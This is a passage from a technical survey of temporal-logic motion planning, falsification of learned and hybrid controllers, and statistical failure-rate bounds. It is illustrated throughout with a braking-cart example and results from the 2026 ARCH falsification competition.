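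The formula νx.(q ∧ ◇x) denotes the largest set of states that satisfy q and have a successor in the same set. From these states the robot can stay in q forever, which in a finite graph requires a cycle. The deterministic fragment of the μ-calculus that Karaman and Frazzoli use can express everything LTL can, and more. Adding states and edges never makes a satisfied formula in this fragment false, so the planner can stop as soon as the current graph satisfies the formula.

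In the paper's main example, a two-variable linear system had to visit two regions infinitely often and avoid a third. The planner needed 3.5 seconds and just over 1,000 sampled states. The paper also mentions limited experiments with up to 12 dimensions that took a few seconds.

Vasile and Belta, in *Sampling-Based Temporal Logic Path Planning* (2013), point out that µ-calculus formulas are hard to write and that no known translation from LTL keeps them reasonably short. They work with LTL directly and build the product of the growing graph with a Büchi automaton. To keep the graph small, they reject any random sample that lies too close to an existing state. The minimum distance shrinks as the graph grows, so the planner can still find narrow passages.

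This kept the graphs very small. Planning a patrol of four regions among four obstacles in the plane required 51 states on average and took seven seconds, almost all of it spent searching the product for an accepting cycle. Planning a patrol of three regions in ten dimensions took 17 seconds, and one of two regions in 20 dimensions took seven and a half minutes. The planner also rejects any straight segment that crosses the border of a region more than once, so a robot cannot enter and leave a region between two states without the planner recording it.

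We can infer little from these dimensions about robots with difficult dynamics. Vasile and Belta assume in all their examples that the robot can move in any direction, which makes it easy to close a cycle. A car closes one only if it returns to an earlier position with the same heading and speed. A task that never ends requires such a cycle, so the planner needs better control of the dynamics than it does for a finite task.

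### When a door may be locked

The plans so far are fixed sequences, but sometimes the right motion depends on what the robot discovers on the way. Ho, Sunberg and Lahijanian (2023), in *Sampling-based Reactive Synthesis for Nondeterministic Hybrid Systems*, consider a robot that searches a burning building without knowing which rooms are blocked or where a person might be. They model each discovery as a mode switch with several possible outcomes. The robot therefore needs a strategy, which is a branching plan that reaches the goal under every outcome.

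The SaBRS planner grows a tree of simulated motions. When a motion triggers an uncertain switch, the planner adds one node for each outcome. A strategy selects one input at each node but must include every outcome of that input. Its cost is the fraction of its end nodes that are outside the goal, so a strategy with cost zero always succeeds.

The planner repeatedly selects a promising strategy and extends it at random. At each node it takes the input a with the lowest value of

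Q(a) − e · √(2 ln N / Nₐ),

where Q(a) is the lowest cost of any strategy that begins with a, N counts visits to the node, and Nₐ counts how often the planner has selected a. The subtracted term grows for neglected inputs, so the planner eventually returns to each of them.

The benchmark was a car whose gearbox may slip into the wrong gear. It was tested in four environments, with 100 runs in each and a limit of 300 seconds. When only one gear change was unreliable, SaBRS succeeded in 93 runs in the hardest environment, compared with 10 for the best earlier planner and none for a plain RRT. In the easiest environment, SaBRS took about four seconds on average and never failed. Ho and colleagues also ran strategies for a two-room search on a real robot.

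### Deadlines

Signal temporal logic adds deadlines, such as "reach the charger within ten minutes". The two 2025 planners described here accept only part of the logic and differ in the dynamics they can handle.

Marchesini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based Planning Under STL Specifications*, convert the formula into a permitted set that changes with time. Suppose a robot is 6 metres from a charger and has to come within 1 metre of it in ten seconds. The set could shrink from a radius of 6 metres to 1 over that time, or half a metre per second. If the robot can move at least that fast, it can always stay inside the set, and a trajectory that does so meets the deadline. The planner grows its tree only inside this set and rejects motions that hit obstacles.

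The method requires linear dynamics and regions with flat sides. It allows "always" and "eventually", including one nested inside the other, as in "always return to the charger within two minutes". A linear program determines the set and maximises the margin by which the formula holds. If the permitted states form a box, the program has a constraint for each corner, and the number of corners doubles with each added state variable. With 12 state variables and four inputs, each subtask needs more than 65,000 unknowns.

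Because the linear program ignores obstacles, the set can exclude valid plans. If a wall forces the robot to move away from the charger first, the detour may leave the shrinking set even though the robot could still arrive in time.

*Multi-layer Motion Planning with Kinodynamic and Spatio-Temporal Constraints* (Chatrola, Leahy and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that handles nonlinear dynamics, but only for tasks that consist of visiting regions, with or without time windows. The planner lists every order of visits that the time windows allow, up to n! for n regions. For each order, it draws a path that ignores the dynamics, then grows a tree of simulated motions near that path. Its cost function favours motions that meet the time windows. Unlike many planners for signal temporal logic, it never has to connect two given states exactly, so it can work with a car model.

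### Which planners are complete, and what that is worth

A planner is probabilistically complete if its chance of finding an existing solution tends to one as samples accumulate. The guarantees differ considerably.

| Planner | Plant | Probabilistic completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | nonlinear robots | not proved |
| Karaman and Frazzoli | discrete-time systems | proof sketch; needs exact one-step steering and a solution with spare control authority |
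| Vasile and Belta | robots with a known steering function | stated, with the proof in a longer version; regions must have nonzero volume |
| Ho and colleagues | hybrid systems with uncertain switches | proved for Lipschitz dynamics, if a strategy with positive clearance exists |
| Marchesini and colleagues | linear systems | they claim plans that approach the optimum, but the search covers only the time-varying set |
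| Chatrola and colleagues | nonlinear robots | claimed, but the search covers only motions near the drawn path |

The proofs need room for error around a solution because random samples almost never hit an exact state. Karaman and Frazzoli assume a solution that never uses the full range of the inputs and whose labels stay the same within some distance ε of each state. Their proof sketch surrounds each state of the solution with a neighbourhood and requires that every point in one neighbourhood can reach every point in the next in a single step. The braking cart can't meet this requirement because it has two state variables but only one input, so the states it can reach in one step form a curve, which can't contain a neighbourhood. The sketch works for their example, which has as many inputs as state variables.

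Ho and colleagues define clearance as a distance within which no condition for a mode switch changes truth value. Taken literally, this definition excludes every continuous motion that enters a switching region, since the motion has to cross the region's edge. Their informal explanation suggests they meant to require that nearby trajectories pass through the same sequence of modes.

Completeness also doesn't guarantee speed. SaBRS is complete because it returns to every strategy infinitely often. In the experiments, the constant e was 0.0005. At that value, an input tried once, whose cost stays 0.1 above that of a well-explored alternative, would not be tried again until ln N exceeds 20,000. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't explain the success rates within 300 seconds.

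The cart has the same problem on a smaller scale. At d = 5 and v = 3.16, full braking stops it 0.0072 metres from the wall. If the planner holds each input for a quarter of a second, braking in the first step must be above 0.99 or the cart cannot stop in time. A uniformly random braking level is high enough less than once in 100 attempts, and the cart needs about a dozen more steps that share the same margin. A complete planner will eventually find a plan, but one that stops after a minute might return no plan.

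If no plan exists, these planners simply run until a time limit, so an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the task is impossible.

### Following the plan with a learned controller

A plan is a list of inputs computed for a model. Wind, slipping wheels and modelling errors push a real robot off course, so a tracking controller has to steer it back towards the planned path. If that controller is a neural network, we need to know how far the robot can stray from the plan. *FaSTrack* (2017), by Herbert, Chen and colleagues, uses the level-set method to compute this distance for the best possible tracking controller.

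FaSTrack treats tracking as a game over the relative state, which describes the robot's position and motion relative to the planned point. The tracking controller minimizes the largest future error, while the planned point and the disturbance maximize it. The planned point is an opponent because the plan is not known in advance. The value function gives the largest future error from each relative state, and its lowest value is the tracking error bound. If the robot starts in a relative state with that value, it stays within the bound for every plan the planner could produce. Computing the value function is slow, but it happens once, before the mission. The planner then only has to enlarge the obstacles by the bound.

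Suppose a cart on a line can accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared in either direction, and follows a planned point that moves at up to 1 metre per second and can reverse at any moment. The bound on the tracking error is 1 metre. When the point moves steadily at full speed, the cart has to match its speed to keep up. If the point then reverses, the relative speed is 2 metres per second, and the cart needs two seconds to match the new velocity, during which the error shifts by 2 metres. The best controller therefore trails the point by 1 metre, so that a reversal takes the error from 1 metre on one side to 1 metre on the other. With a maximum planned speed s and acceleration a, the bound is s²/a, so halving the planned speed reduces it to a quarter.

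A network trained to stay as close to the plan as possible would probably not learn to trail the planned point. If it keeps level with the point, the same reversal produces an error of 2 metres, even if the network then reacts perfectly. Enlarging obstacles by 1 metre would therefore not protect this cart. As with the braking cart, the computation has to include the network itself, so that only the motion of the planned point and the disturbance are free to vary. The resulting bound can't be smaller than the optimal one, and if errors accumulate, there may be no bound.

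For temporal goals, the planner must enlarge every region the robot has to avoid, and shrink every region it has to visit, by the bound on each side. A bound of 1 metre reduces a region 3 metres wide to a strip 1 metre wide, while a bound of 2 metres leaves nothing, so the planner can no longer guarantee the visit. The plan must also meet these stricter conditions between its recorded states. Any numerical error in the computed bound weakens the guarantee.

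A strategy can avoid some of this caution. In another example from Ho and colleagues, a controller keeps a robot within a known radius of its plan while it drives to a charger past a puddle. If the robot gets wet, it must dry on a carpet for ten seconds before reaching the charger. Where there is enough room, SaBRS keeps the whole disc around the plan out of the puddle. Where there isn't, it plans a direct route to the charger in case the robot stays dry and a route via the carpet in case it gets wet. Ho and colleagues assume the radius, so someone would still have to prove it for a learned controller.

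## Searching for counterexamples: tree search, robustness and stress testing

A planner becomes a falsifier for a requirement φ when the user gives it the automaton for ¬φ, and any path it then returns is a counterexample. With a learned controller in the loop, the network computes the control inputs, so the planner chooses only the starting state and disturbances such as wind, sensor errors and the behaviour of other vehicles.

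This kind of falsification needs only a simulator, so it works for large networks and for plants with dozens of variables. Some falsifiers build search trees, as planners do. Others measure how close each run came to violating the formula and use an optimiser to reduce that margin.

### Trees that grow towards a violation

Plaku, Kavraki and Vardi (2007), in *Hybrid Systems*, introduced HyDICE, a tree-based falsifier for hybrid systems with many modes. It divides the state space of each mode into cells and builds a map that connects neighbouring cells and cells linked by a mode switch. The map guides the tree much as in the planner that Bhatia and colleagues published three years later.

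*Hybrid Systems* (Plaku, Kavraki and Vardi, 2009), an extended version, tests HyDICE on a vehicle that crosses a square maze of terrains. Each terrain is a mode with its own second-order dynamics, and one randomly chosen terrain is unsafe. The table shows average times in seconds over 40 safety properties, for a driver who accelerates and steers at random. Each run had a one-hour limit.

| Modes | Plain tree (RRT) | HyDICE without the map | HyDICE |
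|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 256 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| 1,024 | 195.3 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| 4,096 | timeout | 147.1 | 11.1 |
| 16,384 | timeout | 564.8 | 66.1 |
| 1,048,576 | timeout | timeout | 1,198.4 |

With 1,024 modes, HyDICE is about 80 times as fast as the plain tree, but with 16 modes the map takes more time than it saves. The maze generator leaves a route between every pair of terrains, so a violation always exists. The benchmark therefore measures how fast a method finds a route through a maze, which differs from finding a rare error in a controller.

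The second benchmark is closer to a real safety question. Several aircraft fly to their goals, and when two come close, both turn by 90 degrees and fly a half-circle. The falsifier chooses the wind. In the original protocol every aircraft turned the same way, and all the methods found a collision among five aircraft within ten seconds. Plaku and colleagues made the protocol safer by letting each pair choose the turns that keep them furthest apart. With ten aircraft, which have 30 state variables, HyDICE took a median of 30 seconds to find a collision and the plain tree took 242. With 20 aircraft and 60 variables, the medians were 78 and 1,973 seconds. Both problems are far too large for a level-set grid, which can handle four or five variables at most.

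These experiments define failure as reaching an unsafe state. *Falsification of LTL Safety Properties in Hybrid Systems* (Plaku, Kavraki and Vardi, 2009) extends the method to safety formulas in linear temporal logic. An automaton accepts the formula's bad prefixes, and the search follows paths through the product of this automaton and a map of the regions, as in planning.

They tested 12 formulas on 100 random instances of a vehicle with five state variables and ten modes. The formulas forbid the vehicle from visiting certain regions in order, repeating a circuit, or visiting every region on a list, so a counterexample is a path that does what the formula forbids. On the formula with the smallest automaton, the guided search took 18.6 seconds on average, while a plain tree search with the automaton as a monitor took 267 seconds. On the other 11 formulas, the plain tree search exceeded the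 400-second limit, while the guided search averaged between 15 and 293 seconds.

Both the map and the form of the automaton affected the search. Without the map, the search exceeded the limit on seven of the 12 formulas. On one formula, replacing the minimal deterministic automaton (23 states) with the nondeterministic one that a standard tool produced (27 states) raised the time from 22 to 86 seconds. On the next larger formula, the search took 40 seconds with the deterministic automaton and timed out with the nondeterministic one.

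Tree search is most useful when inputs continue throughout a run, because it can extend partial runs that look promising. The braking cart has no disturbances, so only its starting speed can vary. A tree could branch only at its root, which amounts to trying speeds at random. A better search would use how narrowly each cart missed the wall to choose the next speed.

### Robustness

The robustness of a formula is a number that measures this margin. Fainekos and Pappas introduced it for temporal logic in 2006, and Donzé and Maler later developed it for signal temporal logic. Its definition follows the structure of the formula. For a signal x and a time t:

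- ρ(μ(x) ≥ 0, t) = μ(x(t));
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t);
- ρ(φ₁ ∧ φ₂, t) = min{ρ(φ₁, t), ρ(φ₂, t)};
- ρ(φ₁ U_I φ₂, t) = max over t″ in t + I of min{ρ(φ₂, t″), min over t′ from t to t″ of ρ(φ₁, t′)}.

The rules for the other operators follow from these. "Always" takes the minimum over its time interval, "eventually" takes the maximum, and φ₁ ⇒ φ₂ takes the larger of −ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t).

For the cart with v₀ = 1.5 and the formula G (d > 0 ∧ v < 2), the part in brackets has robustness min{d, 2 − v} at each moment. The distance d never falls below 0.375, and 2 − v never falls below 0.5, so the formula has robustness 0.375.

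A positive value means that the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it violates it. Minima and maxima never amplify a change, so the verdict stays the same if every atom's value changes by less than |ρ| at every moment. In the example, the formula would remain true with any errors below 0.375 in the computed distance and speed.

A robustness of zero does not show whether a trajectory satisfies the formula. For example, "the cart stops within 50 seconds", written F_[0,50] (v ≤ 0), has robustness zero for every cart that stops in time, because v reaches 0 but never becomes negative. Writing v ≤ 0.1 instead gives these carts a robustness of 0.1.

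### Falsification as minimisation

Robustness turns the search for a violation into a numerical problem: find the run with the lowest value. S-TaLiRo and Breach, two widely used MATLAB toolboxes, repeat the following cycle:

1. Describe the starting state and each input signal by a few numbers, such as the throttle position at evenly spaced times.
2. Simulate the closed loop.
3. Compute the robustness of the resulting signal.
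4. If it is negative, return the run. Otherwise let an optimiser choose new numbers, and start again unless the budget has run out.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes several successors to S-TaLiRo. Ψ-TaLiRo is a Python version. ARIsTEO is for models that take hours to simulate. It fits a fast approximate model to a few runs, searches that model for failures, and checks each failure on the original model. If the failure does not occur there, ARIsTEO uses the new run to improve the approximation. ATheNA lets engineers combine robustness with a hand-written score that directs the search to inputs they suspect will cause failures.

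### Descent on the braking cart

For the cart and "always d > 0", robustness is the final distance

ρ(v₀) = v₀ − v₀²/2.

Its slope is 1 − v₀, which is positive when v₀ is below 1 metre per second and negative when v₀ is above it. Gradient descent therefore lowers v₀ if it starts below 1 and raises v₀ if it starts above.

With a step size of 0.5, each step multiplies the distance from 1 by 1.5. From 0.8, the search moves to 0.7, 0.55 and 0.325, and stops at 0.1, the lowest permitted speed, with a margin of 0.095. From 1.2, it moves to 1.3, 1.45 and 1.675, and stops at 2.01, the highest permitted speed, with a margin of −0.01. The second search finds the failure, but the first stops at a local minimum, where every small permitted change in speed increases the margin, even though the margin is lower elsewhere.

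The simplest remedy is to restart from random speeds. About 53% of the permitted speeds lie above 1, so five descents have a 98% chance of finding the failure, using a few dozen simulations in all. Independent random tests would need about 720 runs for the same chance. If the top speed were 2.001 instead of 2.01, random testing would need about ten times as many runs, but descent would take almost the same number of steps.

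Simulated annealing can help a single search escape a local minimum. It always accepts a change that lowers robustness and sometimes accepts one that raises it. A search at v₀ = 0.1, where robustness is 0.095, would have to pass through the maximum of 0.5 at v₀ = 1 if it made only small changes. A large random jump can skip that maximum, but only speeds above 1.9, about 6% of the range, give robustness below 0.095.

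Descent is harder in hybrid systems because a small change in the starting state can lead to a different sequence of modes. *Linear Hybrid System Falsification With Descent* (2011) shows this with a pair of trajectories in a navigation benchmark with four continuous variables. *Combined Global and Local Search for the Falsification of Hybrid Systems* (2014) combines a global search with a local one that uses derivatives. Derivatives make the continuous part of the search efficient, but they don't exist for the choice between modes. Unlike most falsifiers, this method places no fixed bound on the length of an error trajectory.

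In *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*, Ernst and Zhang (2018) search for failures without using a slope. Their method tries coarse input signals first, with few levels and long segments, and refines them only where needed. This order makes sense if many failures come from simple, extreme inputs, such as holding the throttle fully open. Ernst and Zhang report that their method consistently beat existing techniques on standard benchmarks.

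### Quantities in different units

A formula that joins different physical quantities can mislead the optimiser even when each quantity varies smoothly. One standard requirement for a car with automatic transmission is: if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 50 for the first 8 seconds. Its robustness is

max{peak engine speed − 3000, 50 − peak car speed}.

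To violate the requirement, the car must exceed 50 while the engine stays below 3,000. If the engine peaks at 4,000 and the car reaches 45, the robustness is max{1000, 5} = 1000. Lowering the engine peak to 3,500 would halve this value, but raising the car's speed to 55 would not change it. The optimiser therefore reduces engine speed, typically by easing the throttle, which also slows the car. The car's speed affects the robustness only once the engine peak is within a few revolutions of 3,000.

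The scale problem is that changing units changes which runs look promising. It never changes the sign of robustness, so the verdict on a run stays correct. Dividing each quantity by its typical range helps, but the user has to choose the ranges well.

ForeSee, a falsifier built on Breach, avoids comparing the two numbers by minimising one part of the formula numerically and using only the true-or-false value of other parts. A poor choice of which part to minimise can still waste the budget, so ForeSee explores different choices with Monte Carlo tree search, which returns most often to those that have worked best so far.

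### Adaptive stress testing

Minimising robustness can return a failure that requires an absurd series of gusts or sensor errors. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. The user supplies a probability distribution for the disturbance at each time step, and reinforcement learning or tree search chooses the disturbances. The reward has two parts:

- at each step, log p(w), where p(w) is the probability density of the chosen disturbance w;
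- at the end, zero if the run failed, and otherwise a large penalty that increases with the distance from failure.

The step rewards add up to the log-likelihood of the whole disturbance sequence, so if the penalty is large enough, the most likely failing run has the highest total reward. Until the search finds a failure, the distance in the penalty guides it, much as robustness does.

Suppose the braking cart starts at 1.5 metres per second and reads its distance sensor every 0.1 seconds. Each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The cart needs 1.125 metres to stop. As it approaches, it takes readings at true distances of 1.55, 1.40, 1.25 and 1.10 metres, so it crashes if it is still coasting after the third reading. This requires an error above 0.10 metres in the second reading and above 0.25 metres in the third.

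The most likely failing sequence has errors just above these two values and no others. Relative to an error-free run, its log-likelihood is −(1² + 2.5²)/2, or about −3.6. Errors of 0.4 at both readings also cause a crash, but their log-likelihood is −16. A falsifier that ignores probability may return either sequence, while adaptive stress testing scores the first higher.

In 2015, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied the method to ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system then in development. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their simulator did not expose its full internal state, so the tree search chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. A sequence of seeds determines the disturbances, so using the same sequence again reproduces the run.

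The result depends on the assumed distribution. If the cart's sensor had one constant bias per run instead of independent errors, a bias above 0.25 metres would cause a crash. About one run in 160 would then fail, compared with one in 1,500 for independent errors, even though each single reading has the same distribution in both cases. An engineer who wrongly assumed independent errors would therefore underestimate the probability of failure.

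### The 2026 falsification competition

The annual ARCH competition has a falsification category in addition to the neural network controller category described earlier. In 2026, eight tools took part and ran ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations in each trial. The teams used their own computers, so the number of simulations is a fairer measure than running time. An independent checker replayed the submitted inputs for the models it supported.

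In one benchmark, a neural network controls the position of a levitating magnet. The input is a reference position between 1 and 3, with three constant segments in the fixed-format version. If the magnet is further from the reference than 0.005 plus 3% of the reference value, it must return to within this tolerance in two seconds and stay there for one second. All the tools that attempted this version found a violation in every trial. Random search needed 277 simulations on average, so roughly one input in 277 violates the requirement.

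The table compares four tools with random search on this benchmark and three others, all with fixed-format inputs. It gives the number of successful trials out of ten, with the average number of simulations in those trials in brackets.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | ForeSee | CRLFal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet returns to its reference | 10 (277) | 10 (129) | 10 (53) | 10 (127) | no result |
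| Car speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 (473) | 10 (31) |
| Low engine speed implies car speed below 50 | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 9 (294) | 10 (252) | 10 (53) |
| Gap between the last two of five cars recovers | 0 | 0 | 1 (557) | 8 (523) | 8 (44) |

On the magnet benchmark, Ψ-TaLiRo needed 76 simulations and GLLMPro, a new tool, needed 158. ATheNA had the lowest count, 53, but its developers wrote the extra score after reverse-engineering the model. The checker also did not confirm the results of ATheNA or ARIsTEO on this benchmark.

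Loosening the tolerance from 3% to 4% completely changed the ranking. GLLMPro still succeeded in every trial, with 170 simulations on average, while ForeSee succeeded in five trials and Ψ-TaLiRo in none. How the tools rank on one neural controller is therefore weak evidence of how they will rank on another.

For the requirement from the discussion of units (third row of the table), ForeSee needed about half as many simulations as random search. ARIsTEO, which uses ordinary robustness, succeeded in only four trials. This is consistent with the scale problem, although ARIsTEO's approximate model may also have contributed to its failures.

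CRLFal, the other newcomer, uses reinforcement learning to build the input step by step, like adaptive stress testing but without regard to likelihood. It receives a reward after each step based on how much the latest behaviour contributes to a violation, whereas robustness gives one number for the whole run. It did well even though its developers limited it to 100 simulations per trial.

GLLMPro uses a large language model, GPT-5, to propose inputs. The prompt contains the requirement, the signal names and the robustness of earlier attempts. For the speed limit of 120, GPT-5's first proposal caused a violation in all ten trials, while random search found none in 15,000 simulations. The names *throttle* and *brake* probably helped, since full throttle without braking is an obvious way to exceed a speed limit. The benchmark has also been public for more than a decade, so it may have been in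 GPT-5's training data. ATheNA's hand-written score for the same requirement also rewards high throttle and low braking, yet its optimiser found no violation in any trial.

Random search does surprisingly well elsewhere. On one gear-change requirement, it needed an average of 1.5 simulations to find a violation, so most inputs violate the requirement and the benchmark can't distinguish good tools from bad ones. The averages also leave out unsuccessful trials, which favors tools that succeed only in easy cases, and Khandait and colleagues do not name a best tool.

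### When the search finds nothing

A counterexample proves that the model violates its specification, provided the simulation is accurate. Integration steps that are too long can skip a mode switch, and tools that check a signal only at certain moments can report false violations. The second problem led to the rejection of some competition results from FalCAuN, which learns a finite automaton from the simulator and model-checks it. Replaying the input with an independent checker catches such errors.

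A search that finds no counterexample proves much less than one that does, because it can return the same result for a safe system and an unsafe one. The braking cart is unsafe with a top speed of 2.01, but descent from a speed of 0.8 ends with a positive margin of 0.095. Reducing the top speed to 1.99 makes the cart safe, and descent from 0.8 ends in the same place with the same margin.

The competition has larger examples. In the last row of the table, 15,000 random simulations produced no violation, but CRLFal found one after an average of 44 simulations in its successful trials. Another neural benchmark is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network, whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds. No tool that attempted it found a violation. The controller may be correct, or the tools may all have missed a violation, as random simulation did in the first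 example.

A search also tests only the kinds of input it is set up to generate. One requirement is that the car must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after engaging it. When the throttle and brake signals could have any piecewise continuous shape, random search found a violation in one trial out of ten. With piecewise constant signals, it found one in all ten trials, after about 20 simulations on average. An engineer who used only the piecewise continuous signals could easily have concluded that the gearbox was correct.

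Plaku and colleagues argue that confidence in a system can grow the longer a falsifier runs without finding a counterexample. They base this on probabilistic completeness, which they believed HyDICE had but had not proved. As with the planners, completeness would not give a convergence rate, so an engineer couldn't tell how much confidence an hour of searching justifies. Their 2007 experiments don't show this either, because every system tested was unsafe.

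Part-X, a method within Ψ-TaLiRo, fits statistical models to the robustness values and estimates, with 95% confidence, what fraction of the inputs cause a violation. For the gap between the last two cars, it found no violation and gave an upper bound of zero on that fraction, although other tools found violations that the checker confirmed. For a requirement on second gear, it again gave an upper bound of zero, even though it had found a violation in every trial and random search needed only 74 simulations on average to find one. These bounds depend on how well the statistical models fit, so they can't replace a proof. Independent random runs allow a bound without such a model, but an optimiser's runs aren't independent, because it chooses each one based on the results of earlier runs.

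## What a number of passed tests establishes

Independent random runs give an upper bound on a controller's failure rate, even when every run passes. The calculation needs no model of the controller, but supporting a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. Rare-event methods need fewer runs because they steer tests towards failure and then correct the estimate for that bias. Sequential tests also save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

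### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction r of all runs. If a tester draws n runs independently, all of them pass with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The tester doesn't know r but can rule out every value that makes n passes too improbable. With 5% as the limit, the remaining values satisfy (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.05, so

r ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is ln 20, or about 2.996, rounded up. The tester can state this bound with 95% confidence because, if the true failure rate r were higher, n tests would all pass less than 5% of the time. This is different from saying that r has a 95% probability of lying below the bound, since that probability would depend on how likely each failure rate was before testing.

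For the braking cart with starting speeds drawn uniformly from 0.1 to 2.01, the true failure rate is 0.01/1.91, or 0.52%. The probability that 300 tests all pass is 0.99476³⁰⁰, about 21%. The tester may then claim only that at most 1% of runs fail, which is true. It would be wrong to conclude that the cart is safe. Finding a failure with 95% probability takes 571 tests.

A claim of at most one failure in a million runs needs about 3 million passes, and one in a billion needs about 3 billion. If each run lasts ten seconds, 3 billion runs take about 950 years of driving, so anyone attempting them would need a fast simulator running in parallel. The controller's true failure rate also has to be well below the claimed rate for it to be likely to pass. If the true rate is one in a million, the controller has a 5% chance of passing all 3 million tests, and at one in ten million the chance is still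 only 74%.

A single failure in 300 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. (The binomial formula used earlier to certify neural value functions covers any number of failures.)

### Why an optimiser's tests don't count

The formula (1 − r)ⁿ assumes that each test fails with probability r, whatever happened in the others. A falsifier breaks this assumption by design. On the cart, for example, gradient descent moves towards slower speeds if it starts below 1 metre per second, as 47% of random starts do. With small steps, it could produce 300 passes from a single random draw. It would produce the same passes even if every cart above 1.5 metres per second crashed, because the search never reaches those speeds. The true failure rate would then be 27%, so a bound of 1% would be badly wrong.

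Failures mislead in the opposite direction, since more than half of all descents find a crash although only 0.52% of carts fail.

A tester can still use an adaptive search to learn where failures are likely. The search must end before the counted tests begin, and those tests must be new, independent draws from a fixed distribution.

### Importance sampling

That distribution need not be the one the controller meets in operation. Let p(x) be the probability density of run x in operation, and q(x) the density from which the tester draws, called the proposal. Importance sampling estimates the failure rate as

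r̂ = (1/N) · Σ w(xᵢ) · fail(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

where fail(x) is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise. A run that the proposal makes ten times as common as it is in operation counts for a tenth. The estimate is right on average if q is positive wherever a failure can occur.

On the cart, half the tests could come from the whole range of speeds and half from the top band, 1.91 to 2.01 metres per second. In that band p is 0.524 and q is 5.26, so w = 0.0995. About 5.3% of tests would then fail, or 16 out of 300, and the estimate would be 16 × 0.0995/300 = 0.53%, with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points. Direct sampling would need about 3,200 tests for the same accuracy.

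Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, point out that binomial bounds don't apply to weighted outcomes. They prove that, with confidence 1 − β,

r ≤ r̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and W is the largest possible weight. Mixing some ordinary tests into the proposal, as in the cart example, keeps W finite. If the ordinary share is 1 − α, no weight exceeds 1/(1 − α), which is 2 for the cart.

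With 300 tests and 95% confidence, this bound is 6.6% for the cart, much higher than the estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the last term, which allows for an unseen failure with weight 2. That term shrinks as 1/N, so the method is more useful with large samples. Dietrich and colleagues ran a million tests on a simulated quadrotor with 12 variables and a height requirement written in signal temporal logic, and obtained a bound of 1.38%. Ordinary sampling gave a bound of 1.43%, and the true rate was about 1.37%.

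#### A proposal that looks in the wrong place

Suppose the cart's top speed is 1.9 and its sensor always overstates the distance by 0.1 metres. Carts then crash at speeds below 0.1056 and above 1.8944, and each of these intervals covers 0.31% of the speed range. A tester who expects only fast carts to crash might draw all test speeds from between 1.8 and 1.9. The estimate then settles at 0.31%, half the true rate, and running more tests makes it look more precise without correcting it.

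Taking 10% of the tests from the whole range makes the estimate right on average, but a slow crash now has weight 10, and there is only a 9% chance of seeing one in 300 tests. So the estimate usually stays near 0.3%, and occasionally a single slow crash raises it above 3%. A small spread among the observed weights doesn't show that the proposal is good, because the large weights belong to failures that haven't occurred in the tests yet.

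A proposal distribution that covers everything broadly can waste samples. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) gives an example with two failure regions, where the proposal draws many samples from the unlikely runs between them.

Many methods learn the proposal from earlier runs. The cross-entropy method, which Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, repeatedly fits a distribution to the weighted failures in the last batch. If a batch contains no failures, the method has nothing to fit, and the usual remedy is to temporarily relax the definition of failure so that a fixed fraction of each batch counts as failing.

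#### Estimates for learned controllers

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimated failure rates for the Go2, a simulated four-legged robot whose neural network adjusts 12 joint targets. The robot fails if it falls, hits the ground with its body or thighs, gets stuck or runs out of time. A second network scored 10,000 possible terrain bumps by how likely they were to cause a failure, and the proposal distribution for sampling them favoured those with high scores.

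From 119,990 weighted runs, He and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000. They then trained a specialist network on risky terrain and used the risk score to choose which of the two networks controls the robot. The combination had an estimated failure rate of 1.47 in 10,000.

He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that places a banana on a plate. From 50 weighted trials, they estimated that the original controller fails 11.15% of the time, with a 95% interval from 6.22% to 16.72%. The weights were so uneven that the 50 trials gave only about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. The researchers fixed the controllers and the risk score before these tests, but their intervals leave out uncertainty in the learned risk score. They describe the results as empirical and not as a safety certification.

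In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events, down to one in a billion, in the random outputs of AI agents. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. They checked it against independently estimated probabilities but did not test it on controllers of physical systems.

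### Multilevel splitting

Some failures develop in stages. Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of each stage given the one before, and multiplies:

r = P(stage 1) · P(stage 2 | stage 1) · … · P(failure | last stage).

The tester runs a batch of simulations, keeps those that reach the first stage, copies them until the batch is full again, and continues each copy with fresh random disturbances.

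The cart with the noisy distance sensor, from the discussion of adaptive stress testing, crashes in about one run in 1,500. It starts at 1.5 metres per second and crashes if it is still coasting after the reading at 1.25 metres. The first stage is reached if the cart is still coasting after the reading at 1.40 metres. Of 1,000 runs, about 107 reach it. Copying these until there are 1,000 and drawing new sensor errors gives about six crashes, so the estimated crash probability is 0.107 × 0.006 = 0.00064, close to the true 0.00067. By contrast, a set of 2,000 complete runs contains no crash about a quarter of the time.

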